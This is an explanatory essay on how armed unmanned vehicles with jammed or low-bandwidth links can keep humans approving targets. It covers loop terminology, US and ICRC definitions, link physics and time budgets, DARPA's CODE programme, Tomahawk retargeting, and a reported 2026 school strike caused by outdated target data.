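# Human approval of targets for unmanned vehicles with weak communication links

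## In the loop, on the loop, and what a weak link takes away

Armed unmanned vehicles are aircraft, boats, submersibles and ground vehicles that carry weapons but no crew. An operator usually controls one from a distance over a communications link, which carries pictures and sensor readings to the operator and orders to the vehicle. In war, jamming, distance, water or the need to stay silent often leaves that link weak or absent. Armed forces have therefore looked for ways to have a person make the decision to attack while they still can. Governments, lawyers and humanitarian organisations disagree about which of these methods leave that person in charge of who dies.

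A small armed drone might be searching a road behind enemy lines when its camera picks up what looks like a military truck. The operator, some kilometres away, sees a few frames before jamming breaks up the video. The drone can still fly, and it may be able to follow the truck and hit it without help. If the operator had already marked the truck, a person chose the target and the machine only finishes the attack. If the operator was still deciding, the outcome depends on the lost-link default, which determines whether the vehicle holds fire, returns or continues the attack when it can no longer reach its supervisor. Somebody set that default before take-off, without having seen this truck. If the drone's software allows an attack on anything that resembles a military truck, the strike goes ahead as it would have with a working link, except that nobody is watching.

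This is close to ordinary practice in Ukraine, at least according to Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an opinion piece on the law-of-war forum of West Point's Lieber Institute. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander who says drones saturate the ground for roughly 25 kilometres on each side of the front. Jamming there routinely cuts the operator's link, and automated guidance completes the attack. The operator's role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres before impact.

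### The three loop terms

An engagement is one use of force against one target. An authorisation is a person's decision that a weapon may attack a given target, or any target in a given set. The usual vocabulary for how the two relate speaks of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting:

- Human in the loop: the weapon cannot attack a target until a person has approved that attack.
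- Human on the loop: the weapon may select and attack targets unless a supervising person stops it.
- Human out of the loop: the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation, and no person can intervene.

When the link fails, a weapon that needs approval for each attack cannot attack until contact returns, so a human still decides on every attack. A supervised weapon set to continue after losing its link operates with the human out of the loop until the outage ends, even though nobody has changed a setting. It still treats the supervisor's silence as consent, and it cannot distinguish a supervisor who agrees from one who cannot get through.

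Some weapons are designed to work without a link. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a statement by the British disarmament group Article 36, quotes a report of weapons programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

### Two official definitions

Officials mostly classify weapons using a different term, "autonomous", and they do not all define it the same way. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. This includes operator-supervised systems, which are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon therefore still counts as autonomous under the US definition when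 a person can veto its engagements.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The glossary's examples of such a group are a particular flotilla of enemy vessels and a particular formation of tanks. A general class of targets, or a model of tank, does not qualify. The weapon can still automatically find and track potential targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer to impact.

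The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings trigger a strike when they match a generalised target profile, which is a set of features such as shape, heat or radar signal. The technology can be crude and need not involve AI.

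The two definitions agree on many weapons. A ship's close-in gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles is autonomous under both. If the operator marked the truck before the video failed, the Department of Defense would call the drone semi-autonomous, and the ICRC says that "locking on" to pre-defined targets does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. If the drone may attack any military truck it finds, both would call it autonomous.

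The ICRC and the Department of Defense differ most clearly on mines. The ICRC counts a mine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon because the victim's weight or movement sets it off. The Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive.

A less obvious difference, over missiles that find their target after launch, matters more for weak links. Suppose an operator launches a missile at a column of trucks last seen on a road, and the missile's seeker switches on only when it gets there. The Department of Defense lists such "lock-on-after-launch" munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's procedures maximise the probability that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. The label depends on the operator's intention and on good procedure. If the trucks have left the road and a tanker taking fuel to a village is there instead, the missile is still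 semi-autonomous by definition, though no person selected the tanker. The same missile looks autonomous on the ICRC's test, because a match between sensor readings and a profile triggers the strike. This is an inference, since the ICRC does not name this type of missile and its exemption for pre-defined targets might cover it. The ICRC does name sensor-fused munitions and certain loitering munitions (which circle an area until a target appears) as autonomous.

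The American label matters in practice because a purely semi-autonomous weapon does not need an extra review by senior officials. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the 2023 text kept the 2012 definition, except that it dropped "human" before "operator" and then defined an operator as a person. That wording may have changed since. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update. A client note from the law firm Crowell, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline is 3 September. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions but keeping their structure.

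Calling a whole weapon "autonomous" can mislead, because only some of its functions may run without a person. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate at least four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person does the targeting. A sentry gun with motion detectors finds targets by itself but stays where its owners put it. For a vehicle with a poor link, targeting is the function that matters. A drone that flies itself for six hours and then waits for a person to approve the strike still has a human in the loop.

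### Which loop?

The phrase "human in the loop" also lumps together decisions that different people make at different times. A commander first decides whether to use force. Someone then chooses a mission and a weapon for it. Finally, someone decides whether to use that weapon against a particular target, such as a truck.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, emphasises the difference between the higher decisions and the last one. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, and he points out that the directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The drafters deliberately left it out and required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a person can exercise well before the weapon finds a target.

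Horowitz's examples show how a person can be inside one loop and outside another. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 to protect ships against missiles and aircraft. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. In that mode, a commander has authorised the gun's use and an operator has chosen the setting, but nobody approves each burst of fire. Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile that uses a computer vision algorithm to look for its target in a place without communications. A commander authorises force and a pilot launches the missile, but after that no one can override it. In a harder case, a future uncrewed combat aircraft is sent to attack enemy bombers and launches its own missiles when it identifies one. The last human decision is then the commander's choice to send the aircraft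 on that mission.

A drone operator who approves every strike on a shift is in the engagement loop, but may have had no say in whether to fight there or which weapons to use.

Horowitz concludes that officials should drop the loop language and speak of human responsibility. He has a point that the loop terms cause confusion, but a commander's prior authorisation is also present with an unguided shell or a mine, so it cannot distinguish one arrangement from another. The ICRC agrees in its 2025 paper that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out the attack. They disagree about how much that decision determines. In its position of May 2021 the ICRC wrote that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", and the ICRC (2026) still maintains that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike. The loop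 terms stay useful if they refer only to the single engagement. The earlier decisions then need a separate description of who made them, when, and what that person knew.

### What a link carries and why it fails

How well a link supports a human decision depends on its bandwidth, latency and availability. Bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second. Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. Availability is the share of the time that the link works, though the decision depends on whether it works in the minute when the vehicle finds a possible target.

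Approval also requires the link to work in both directions, because the vehicle must send evidence to the operator and the operator must send back an answer. Either direction can fail while the other still works. The operator who lost the video of the truck may still be able to send a command, but would be deciding without seeing the truck.

Jamming drowns the signal in noise. Claude Shannon's formula for the ceiling on a channel's data rate shows the effect:

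C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum data rate in bits per second, B the width of the radio channel in hertz, and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a channel one megahertz wide and a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, the maximum is about 6.7 megabits per second. If a jammer raises the noise until it is ten times stronger than the signal, the maximum falls to about 0.14 megabits per second. Real radios do worse than the formula and may lose contact altogether. But jamming can also leave a slower link, on which live video fails first while a still picture or a line of text may get through. Even a modest video stream of one megabit per second needs about eighteen times what a dial-up line carries (at most about 56 kilobits per second).

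Most high-bandwidth radio travels in nearly straight lines, so the horizon limits its range. Over flat ground, the range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a 9-metre mast, an operator can reach a drone at 100 metres from about 53 kilometres away. If the drone drops to 4 metres, the range shrinks to about 20 kilometres. Hills and buildings shorten it further, so a vehicle that descends towards its target tends to lose contact just when the operator has to decide. A relay aircraft or satellite can carry the signal beyond the horizon, but it gives an enemy another target to jam or destroy. A signal through a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres up, also takes about a quarter of a second each way.

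Any transmission can give away the sender's position, so a crew may choose to have a vehicle receive but never transmit. Such a vehicle can in principle receive an order to stop, but it cannot send back information about what it has found.

Radio travels especially poorly through water. In seawater, a one-megahertz signal loses nearly two thirds of its amplitude every 25 centimetres. Very low frequencies reach somewhat deeper but carry very little data. Underwater vehicles therefore communicate mostly by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. At a range of 15 kilometres, a question and its answer take 20 seconds, during which a ship at 20 knots moves about 200 metres. A submerged vehicle can surface to use radio, but this makes it easier to find.

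A cable avoids most of the problems of a weak radio link. Carey notes that some drones in Ukraine trail an optical fibre, which jammers cannot disrupt, though the fibre's length limits the drone's range.

### What approval of each attack assumes

According to Carey's Lieber Institute essay, human approval of every engagement depends on a communications link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare. Any one of these can be missing when the other two are present. A perfect video feed doesn't help if the target will be out of sight in two seconds or the operator is watching five other feeds.

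Carey thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three, and he calls the requirement of human approval for each lethal engagement "effectively dead". His evidence supports a narrower claim. He grants that fibre-optic drones keep their link and that deliberate approval still works where nobody is jamming. On attention, he cites operators' reports that engagements come faster than they can meaningfully review, but he gives no measurements. His claim about links is better supported than his claim about attention, and Horowitz expects the same problem with links in the Indo-Pacific, where US forces are preparing for possible combat without reliable communications.

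The record of older autonomous weapons offers limited reassurance about vehicles with weak links. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use these weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Many are fixed in place. The supervisor of a ship's gun can be on the same ship, connected to the gun by cable. A vehicle that travels out of range of its link loses that supervision, and it may also leave the area its users had checked for civilians.

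Five arrangements are meant to keep target decisions with a person when the link is weak. They differ in when the person decides, and therefore in what the link must carry at that moment.

| Arrangement | When the person decides | What the link must carry at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a fixed target | Before launch, about one known object or place | Nothing; the crew loads the target before departure |
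| Approval of a set of targets | Before launch, about a list of objects or a description | Nothing; the crew loads the list or description before departure |
| Evidence over a slow link | After the vehicle has found a possible target | A still picture or a few facts to the person, then a yes or no to the vehicle |
| Target lock before the link fails | While the operator can still see the object | A view good enough to recognise the object, and the command that marks it; nothing afterwards |
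| Supervision with a veto | After the machine has selected a target, if the person objects | Notice of the coming attack, and a stop command that arrives in time |

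## What a person can judge over a dial-up-speed link

An operator's message approving or rejecting an attack must identify the target, give a yes or no, and prove that it came from the right person, which might take 50 bytes. A usable photograph of the target takes about a thousand times as much data, and a few seconds of video takes even more. A link can therefore be good enough to carry the approval but too poor to show the operator what the weapon will hit.

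### How long the evidence takes to arrive

The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the link's data rate. A 50-kilobyte still image contains 400,000 bits, so it takes about 7 seconds at 56 kilobits per second and about 167 seconds at 2.4 kilobits per second. A 100-byte text report takes only a third of a second at the slower rate.

| Message | Size | Time at 56 kilobits per second | Time at 2.4 kilobits per second |
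|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | 50 bytes | 0.007 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| Text report | 100 bytes | 0.014 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| Small snapshot | 10–20 kilobytes | 1.4–2.9 seconds | 33–67 seconds |
| Still image | 50 kilobytes | 7 seconds | 167 seconds |
| Ten seconds of low-quality video | 375 kilobytes | 54 seconds | 21 minutes |

The video row is based on 300 kilobits per second, the lowest rate that *QoE Optimization for Live Video Streaming in UAV-to-UAV Communications* (2021) gives for 240p, a picture only 240 lines high. Sharp live video needs megabits per second. Real transmissions take longer than the table shows, because every link uses some capacity for addressing, error correction and resending lost data.

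Armed forces have to work with rates like these. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (Xu, 2026) puts the data rates available to small drones over tactical radios, satellite connections and contested spectrum at between a few kilobits and about a megabit per second. Under water, off-the-shelf acoustic modems reach at most 62.5 kilobits per second, according to *Above and Below* (2026), a study of robots that build a shared map from the surface and from below it. At that speed the 50-kilobyte still would take 6.4 seconds to send, plus the sound's travel time, though acoustic modems generally reach their top speeds only over short distances. The robots in the study averaged between 0.95 and 3.38 kilobits per second across three sites, because they exchanged heavily reduced sonar data instead of full images. Another robot can use such data to align its map, but a person would struggle to tell a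 warship from a ferry with it.

### The time budget

Sending the picture is only one of the delays. The picture may then wait while the operator deals with something else, the operator has to look at it and decide, and the answer has to travel back. Remote approval works only if

sending + queue + judgement + return < time the target stays valid

Suppose the picture takes 7 seconds to send and waits 20 seconds in the queue, the operator takes 15 seconds to judge it, and the reply takes 1 second. The approval arrives after 43 seconds, which is 13 seconds too late if the target is visible for only 30 seconds.

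A faster link would not be enough in this case, because the other steps would take 36 seconds even if the picture arrived instantly. Without the queue, the whole exchange would take 23 seconds over the same slow link, which is within the time available. The length of the queue depends on how many vehicles one person supervises, so understaffing, like jamming, can prevent a person from deciding in time.

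The 15 seconds for judgement is an assumption, but there is some evidence on how long simpler decisions about vehicles take. *Front-to-Back* (2026) tested 25 people on recognising the same vehicle in photographs from different angles. The median decision took about 8 seconds with the full picture and 7 with a crop, and a quarter of the decisions took roughly 13 seconds or more. Wrong answers were slower, with a median of about 20 seconds, so a deadline that suits the typical case would cut off many of the hard ones. Deciding whether to attack a vehicle should take longer than deciding whether two photographs show the same one.

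Meanwhile the target may be moving. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) covers 645 metres during the 43-second exchange. At 2.4 kilobits per second, it would be 2.5 kilometres away before the operator received the whole picture. The drone can still apply the approval to the right car if it has followed it throughout. If it has lost the car, it must find one again and decide without the operator that it is the same car.

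The reasons for attacking a target can also stop being valid while it stays in view. An operator might approve a strike on a parked truck because the picture shows nobody near it. If the weapon takes another 20 seconds to arrive after the 43-second exchange, the picture is 63 seconds old at impact. A person could walk nearly 90 metres in that time. A commander can set an expiry time for each approval, but has to guess how quickly a street the drone has only just found might fill with people.

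### DARPA's CODE programme

From 2014 to 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran a programme on fighting with links this poor. The programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), aimed to give existing unmanned aircraft new software so that a team of them could find and attack moving targets on land and at sea despite jamming. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) listed three phases with budgets of $14.3 million, $15 million and $25 million.

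DARPA also wanted to use fewer operators. Each unmanned aircraft then needed several, and DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) envisaged one person commanding six or more aircraft. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), a notice to companies, counts cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft. It also proposes that several aircraft look at a target from different angles and with different sensors to improve identification. The aircraft could share those views over short links with each other, which are harder to jam than a long link to the commander.

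The comparison with dial-up comes from *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018). Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, reports that CODE's technical specifications required developers to assume no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander, about the speed of a 1997 modem. He estimates that such a link could carry a snapshot of 10 to 20 kilobytes every two to three seconds, which is consistent with that data rate. He told Atherton much the same for *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018). Scharre argues that even an untrained person could make out trucks or military vehicles in such a picture, so a person could approve each target with little bandwidth. That is plausible for recognising a vehicle, but the same picture may not show who is standing next to it.

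The aircraft were to send the commander mainly recommendations rather than raw footage, and the commander could approve a recommendation, reject it or tell the aircraft to collect more data. Scharre describes a May 2016 video demonstrating the interface, in which the commander draws a box on a map and orders a group of aircraft to search it and destroy all anti-aircraft artillery inside. As the aircraft find objects, the commander confirms what each one is. The software then prompts the commander separately for permission to strike. In one case it recommends attacking an object it identifies, with 90 percent confidence, as a surface-to-air missile system. The commander sees a photograph and a diagram of the expected damage, which shows a hospital just outside the danger area, and clicks "Yes".

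In that video the human is in the loop. Scharre describes another CODE video in which a team of aircraft is on its way to a target that a person chose when an unexpected high-priority target appears. Some of the aircraft divert to attack it under the commander's supervision but apparently without asking for approval, which puts the human on the loop. According to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016), the software shows the commander a new plan and then, "depending on pre-set mission rules", either carries it out directly or waits for approval. So whether a person approves each strike was a setting that someone would choose before the mission.

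Scharre asked Bradford Tousley, who directed the DARPA office responsible for CODE, the same question. Tousley said the answer would depend on the rules of engagement, which might be looser in an intense war. He still wanted "some low data rate" to keep a person involved. But a link with a low data rate can support very different kinds of involvement, from approving each target to watching a map of the team's progress.

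The flight tests concentrated on the aircraft. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) reports that in the second phase, teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew modified Tigershark drones at China Lake in California, with the software controlling direction, altitude, speed and sensors. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software. Three weeks of ground and flight tests followed later in 2018 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six live aircraft and 24 virtual ones. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) says that a human commander gave the aircraft their objectives and at first supervised them. DARPA then denied them communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. Without live human direction, they continued to search for and engage both planned and unexpected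 targets behind simulated air defences. These were test engagements, with the aircraft standing in for strike aircraft.

DARPA's account of the Yuma tests does not show how well the commander judged targets. It does not report how many targets the commander approved, how long each decision took, how many approvals were mistaken, whether the commander would have decided differently with full video, or whether anyone had authorised attacks on unexpected targets before the link went down. The tests give little support for human approval over a slow link, because they mainly showed aircraft continuing with no link at all, when nobody could approve targets.

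A final demonstration in February 2019 used six live aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones in four runs. According to DARPA (2019), an aircraft that lost contact with its operator used to revert to its last programmed mission, whereas a CODE team could adapt and respond to new targets as they appeared. The programme aimed to reduce the data a commander needs, and it also gave aircraft more freedom to act by default when the link was lost.

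### How much detail a person needs

Engineers have long used a method that John Johnson devised for night-vision equipment to estimate what people can make out in an image. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018), which applies the method to drone surveillance, distinguishes three tasks. Detection means noticing that something significant is in the picture. Recognition means telling what class it belongs to, such as car or truck. Identification means telling members of a class apart, such as a man from a woman.

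The method measures detail in line pairs, meaning how many pairs of dark and light lines would fit across the object and still look separate. A digital image needs at least two pixels for each pair. The usual figures for an even chance of success are about one line pair across the object for detection, four for recognition and eight for identification. A standard curve gives the probability P for other amounts of detail:

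P = xᴱ / (1 + xᴱ), with E = 2.7 + 0.7x

Here x is the number of line pairs across the object divided by the number that gives a 50 percent chance. The chance rises steeply with x, from about 11 percent at x = 0.5 to about 95 percent at x = 2.

In a still 640 pixels wide that shows 100 metres of ground, a truck 2.5 metres wide covers 16 pixels, or eight line pairs, which gives the operator an even chance of identifying it. A person half a metre wide covers about three pixels. On the curve, the operator has an 86 percent chance of noticing that person but only about a 1 percent chance of identifying them. To give the person eight line pairs at the same pixel count, the camera would have to zoom in until the picture showed only 20 metres of ground. The operator would then lose sight of most of the surroundings, which are also needed for a decision about people.

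These estimates are optimistic because they assume unlimited time to look and ignore how compression degrades the image. Even perfect identification in Johnson's sense would not show whether a man is a soldier, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. The operator also needs to see how the man behaves and know something about the place.

*Front-to-Back* tests cropping more directly, though only for vehicles. Participants answered correctly 94.0 percent of the time with full images and 92.2 percent with crops, a difference of nine answers out of 500 that could easily be chance. So cropping may make it only slightly harder for an operator to identify a vehicle, but it could make it much harder to judge whether an attack would hit anyone else, because those people may be in the part of the image that was removed.

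The evidence on frame rate comes mostly from studies of people steering or aiming. *Investigation of minimum frame rate for low-latency planetary surface teleoperations* (2017) reviews several of them. In one, players of a shooting game did up to seven times worse at four frames per second than at 30. In another, operators coped with low resolution and poor colour but performed considerably worse below five frames per second. CODE's estimated rate of one snapshot every two or three seconds is about a tenth of that. This would be a serious problem for someone flying the drone by hand, but a person approving a target can study a still for as long as the time budget allows. The results suggest that a link good enough for approval can be useless for taking manual control if something goes wrong.

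### What a compressed still leaves out

A single still doesn't show movement. A truck in the image might be driving towards the front or standing at a checkpoint, and a man beside it might be loading ammunition or have just climbed out with his hands up. Two stills taken a few seconds apart show whether the truck has moved, but they can easily miss a brief gesture. A text report can include the truck's direction of travel, but the operator then depends on the machine's description.

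A weak link also makes it harder to judge what is around the target. The CODE interface showed the hospital near the missile system, presumably because somebody had put the hospital on a map. A family that had stopped its car nearby would not be on a map. The operator could learn about them only if they had arrived before the camera took the picture and the picture showed them in enough detail to notice, so a cropped image with nobody visible is weak evidence that the surrounding area is empty.

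Pictures sent with newer compression methods may also contain details that the camera did not record. *AquaScope* (2025) sends underwater pictures between divers' mobile devices as compact codes, from which a generative model at the other end rebuilds the image. *Cross-Modal Semantic Successive Refinement for Generative Image Communication over Underwater Acoustic Channels* (2026) sends a text description and some visual features, from which the receiver generates a picture. In simulations with everyday photographs and recorded underwater channels, adding the visual features improved the result.

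Neither system is for weapons. A good likeness may be enough for a diver sharing a picture of a reef, but an operator deciding on an attack would have reason to worry about invented details. When an ordinary compressed image loses data, it tends to look blurred or broken, so the operator can see that something is missing. A generative model can fill the gap with whatever usually appears in such pictures. If it has learned that trucks of a certain shape usually carry rocket launchers, it might draw a launcher. The operator would then be confirming the machine's guess with a picture made from the same guess. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a result of either study, but it is a reason to prefer a blurred picture to one with invented details.

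### When the machine chooses the evidence

A vehicle on a slow link cannot send everything, so its software selects which objects to report, which frame to send and where to crop it. The software often adds a label and a confidence score. Human approval is therefore better at catching false alarms than omissions. An operator who receives a picture of a tractor labelled as a rocket launcher can reject it. If the software correctly reports a launcher but does not detect the children behind it, the operator may see no reason to reject the target.

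Xu measured how much such omissions can reduce accuracy. In his system, a drone runs detection and tracking software onboard and sends short records, averaging 25 bytes, of events such as several people converging on one spot. A language model on the ground then answers multiple-choice questions about what happened. On his development data, the model answered 74.3 percent correctly using records sent at only 0.13 kilobits per second. It answered 57.4 percent correctly from the questions alone, and a related model given video at 100 kilobits per second answered 59.6 percent correctly.

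The advantage disappeared on the data Xu had set aside for the final test, where records from the drone's software were no better than receiving nothing. But when Xu built the records from the dataset's annotated tracks instead of the software's detections, they beat the 100-kilobit video by 13 percentage points. This suggests that the short messages could carry the information and that the weak point was the software's detection. On a small onboard computer, the software could process only 4.5 frames per second, and at the frame rate it could keep up with, the share of events it found fell from 69 to 28 percent.

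Xu's readers were language models, so the experiment does not show how well people would do with the same records. It does show that a very small message can be nearly useless even when the link works perfectly. The design would also help a human reader because the software can report when it cannot judge whether an event has happened, and give a reason. The operator can then distinguish "nobody is there" from "could not tell", which would look the same if the software sent nothing.

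*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) describes a test in which people used machine-written support during a simulated drone search for disaster casualties. Participants reported a lower workload with the AI's help. They also rated it highly for trust and gave it an average of 4.5 for clarity, with none below 3.5. These ratings reflect participants' impressions of the support, and they could be much the same if the summaries were clear but wrong. For approving attacks, a more useful test would plant errors in the summaries and count how many the operators caught.

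Even a message with little detail can be worth sending, because the operator may have information that the vehicle lacks. If the operator knows that an aid convoy is due on a road, or that a friendly patrol has just reported from it, a 100-byte text giving the target's position on that road is enough for the operator to refuse approval. This works only if somebody has told the operator about the convoy or patrol in time.

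Operators can also rely less on the machine's choice by asking for more data. CODE's plans allowed for this, and the supervisor of a team of exploring robots has done it. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the supervisor watched compressed images from one underground robot at a time and could request particular sensor data to understand a situation better. A person approving a strike might ask for a wider view or a second angle in the same way. With the figures used earlier and no queue, the first picture arrives after 7 seconds. If the operator immediately asks for another, the request takes 1 second, the new picture 7, the judgement 15 and the reply 1. The answer arrives after 31 seconds, one second after the target has gone.

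## Approval before launch, as with a cruise missile

The simplest way to handle the lack of a communication link is to make all targeting decisions before launch. People choose a fixed target, such as a bunker or a bridge. Analysts check what it is, and planners pick the exact point to hit, the warhead, the route and the time. Someone estimates how many civilians the blast is likely to hurt, and a commander approves the attack. The crew then loads the coordinates and launches, so people have chosen the target even if the radio is jammed in flight.

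The Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from US and British warships, has worked like this for most of its history. It is in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead of about 450 kilograms. In earlier generations, each missile was limited to a single pre-planned target, according to Byrnes, a Navy strike officer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (2005). One version, described in a later history from the Institute, scattered bomblets and could hit several targets on one flight, but planners set those in advance too.

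According to the same history, the missiles of the 1991 Gulf War navigated over the sea by measuring their own acceleration and turns. Over land they compared the shape of the ground with a stored map, and near the target they compared the view with a stored picture and made final corrections. The missiles therefore steered themselves, and Byrnes says that early Tomahawks could also make one decision about the attack, which was to abort if the chance of destroying the target looked too low.

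None of this checked whether the attack was still justified. A matching picture confirms that the missile has reached the right place, but a barracks that has become a clinic may look the same from above. Accuracy was already good by 1991. In *Cruise Missiles* (1995), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that Tomahawks hit their aim points at rates approaching those of crewed precision aircraft. The choice of aim point is therefore the more worrying source of error.

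### What the Tomahawk's link carries

The Tactical Tomahawk, or Block IV, entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *Tomahawk Cruise Missile*, operators can switch the missile in flight to any of 15 pre-programmed alternate targets or redirect it to any GPS coordinates. Operators can therefore choose a target that nobody had considered before launch.

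Byrnes describes the main messages:

| Message | Direction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Health and status | Missile to controller | Estimated distance and time to the target, probability of destroying it, results of self-tests |
| Flex | Controller to missile | An order to switch to another outcome planned before launch |
| Retarget | Controller to missile | A newly planned last part of the mission |
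| Aimpoint update | Controller to missile | A new target location, to which the missile flies directly |
| Imagery | Missile to controller | A digital picture taken along the route |

Apart from the picture, most of these messages can be very short. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) says in its fiscal year 2004 assessment, *Tactical Tomahawk Weapon System (TTWS)*, that the missile can send only "limited imagery".

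Trimble reported in *Flight International* that even with this modest traffic, the link worked only half the time in one cycle of development tests. A Navy official traced the problem to a 5-kilohertz modem limited to three channels, and to the rule that a separate controller allots satellite time and enforces limits on each message. If 5 kilohertz was the width of the radio channel, Shannon's formula gives a ceiling of about 33 kilobits per second with a signal 100 times stronger than the noise. A 50-kilobyte still image would then take at least 12 seconds to send, plus any wait for satellite time.

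In 2004, DOT&E advised against using the missile's post-launch control until the Navy had fixed its bandwidth, operator training and documentation. Two years later, DOT&E's *Tomahawk Missile and Tomahawk Command and Control System* still called the feature "high risk", partly because it needed reliable communications. DOT&E did not judge post-launch control effective until its assessment for fiscal year 2007, *Tomahawk Missile and Weapon System*. During those roughly three years, the missile was still useful because it could fly the older kind of mission, with everything settled before launch.

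Given that fallback, a missile that loses its link presumably continues to the target it already has, so its default is to attack. Byrnes's list has no separate order to cancel, though an operator who can send new coordinates could presumably steer the missile somewhere harmless. This matters because attackers have a legal duty to call off an attack found to be unlawful.

The link lets people decide later, but it supplies little of the evidence they would need. In Byrnes's main example, a circling missile photographs a target that another missile has already hit, and the controller uses the picture to decide whether to send a second one. The picture shows damage from the last strike, so to learn that a bus has stopped beside the next target, the controller would usually need another source, such as a surveillance aircraft. The facts about a stored alternate target may also be as old as the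 original plan. Controllers' attention is limited too. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an experiment in which operators did worse with 16 Tomahawks than with 8 or 12.

### How old the information is at impact

A commander approves an attack on the basis of what analysts knew at some earlier time. By the time the missile arrives, the age of that information is

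age at approval + wait before launch + flight time

At 240 metres per second, a missile takes about 70 minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers nearly six kilometres in that time, so a street that is empty in a photograph taken at launch may have people on it at impact. Planners can compensate, for example by striking an office at night, but they are then relying on people's habits, which a holiday or an air raid can change.

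A building's military status usually changes more slowly, so rechecking it can seem less urgent. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawks hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

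Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings of a US military investigation reported by The New York Times (2026). The school building had once been part of the neighboring military base. Satellite images showed both in one compound in 2013, but by 2016 they showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). An analyst had noted that the site seemed to have changed, but the note stayed in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the database that officers used to build the strike list.

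*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that the targeting software warned, at least in general terms, that records needed rechecking, and that commanders in a hurry set the warnings aside. Much of the intelligence on the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, which is understandable because a launcher can move overnight. But this left fixed sites, the targets best suited to approval before launch, largely unverified.

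These accounts come mostly from unnamed officials. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described a combination of failures, including too little time, cuts to civilian protection staff, and too much reliance on AI tools. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

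If the accounts are right, the missiles went where people had sent them. Nearly all of the delay came before launch, so a faster link would have helped only if somebody had known what correction to send. People approved the strike in the ordinary sense, but they were judging a compound as it had been about a decade earlier. Fixed coordinates give a person firm control over where a weapon strikes, but control over who dies depends on how recently somebody checked the place.

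### The argument from existing weapons

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who wants to drop the loop vocabulary, uses weapons like these to defend more autonomous ones. His argument can be set out as follows:

- Armed forces have long used guided missiles that nobody supervises after launch, and most people who accept military force at all accept these missiles.
- Such missiles still involve human judgement, because a responsible commander authorises force and a trained person decides to launch.
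- An autonomous weapon can go into action under the same authority.
- It therefore keeps human judgement too, even if no person approves its particular target.

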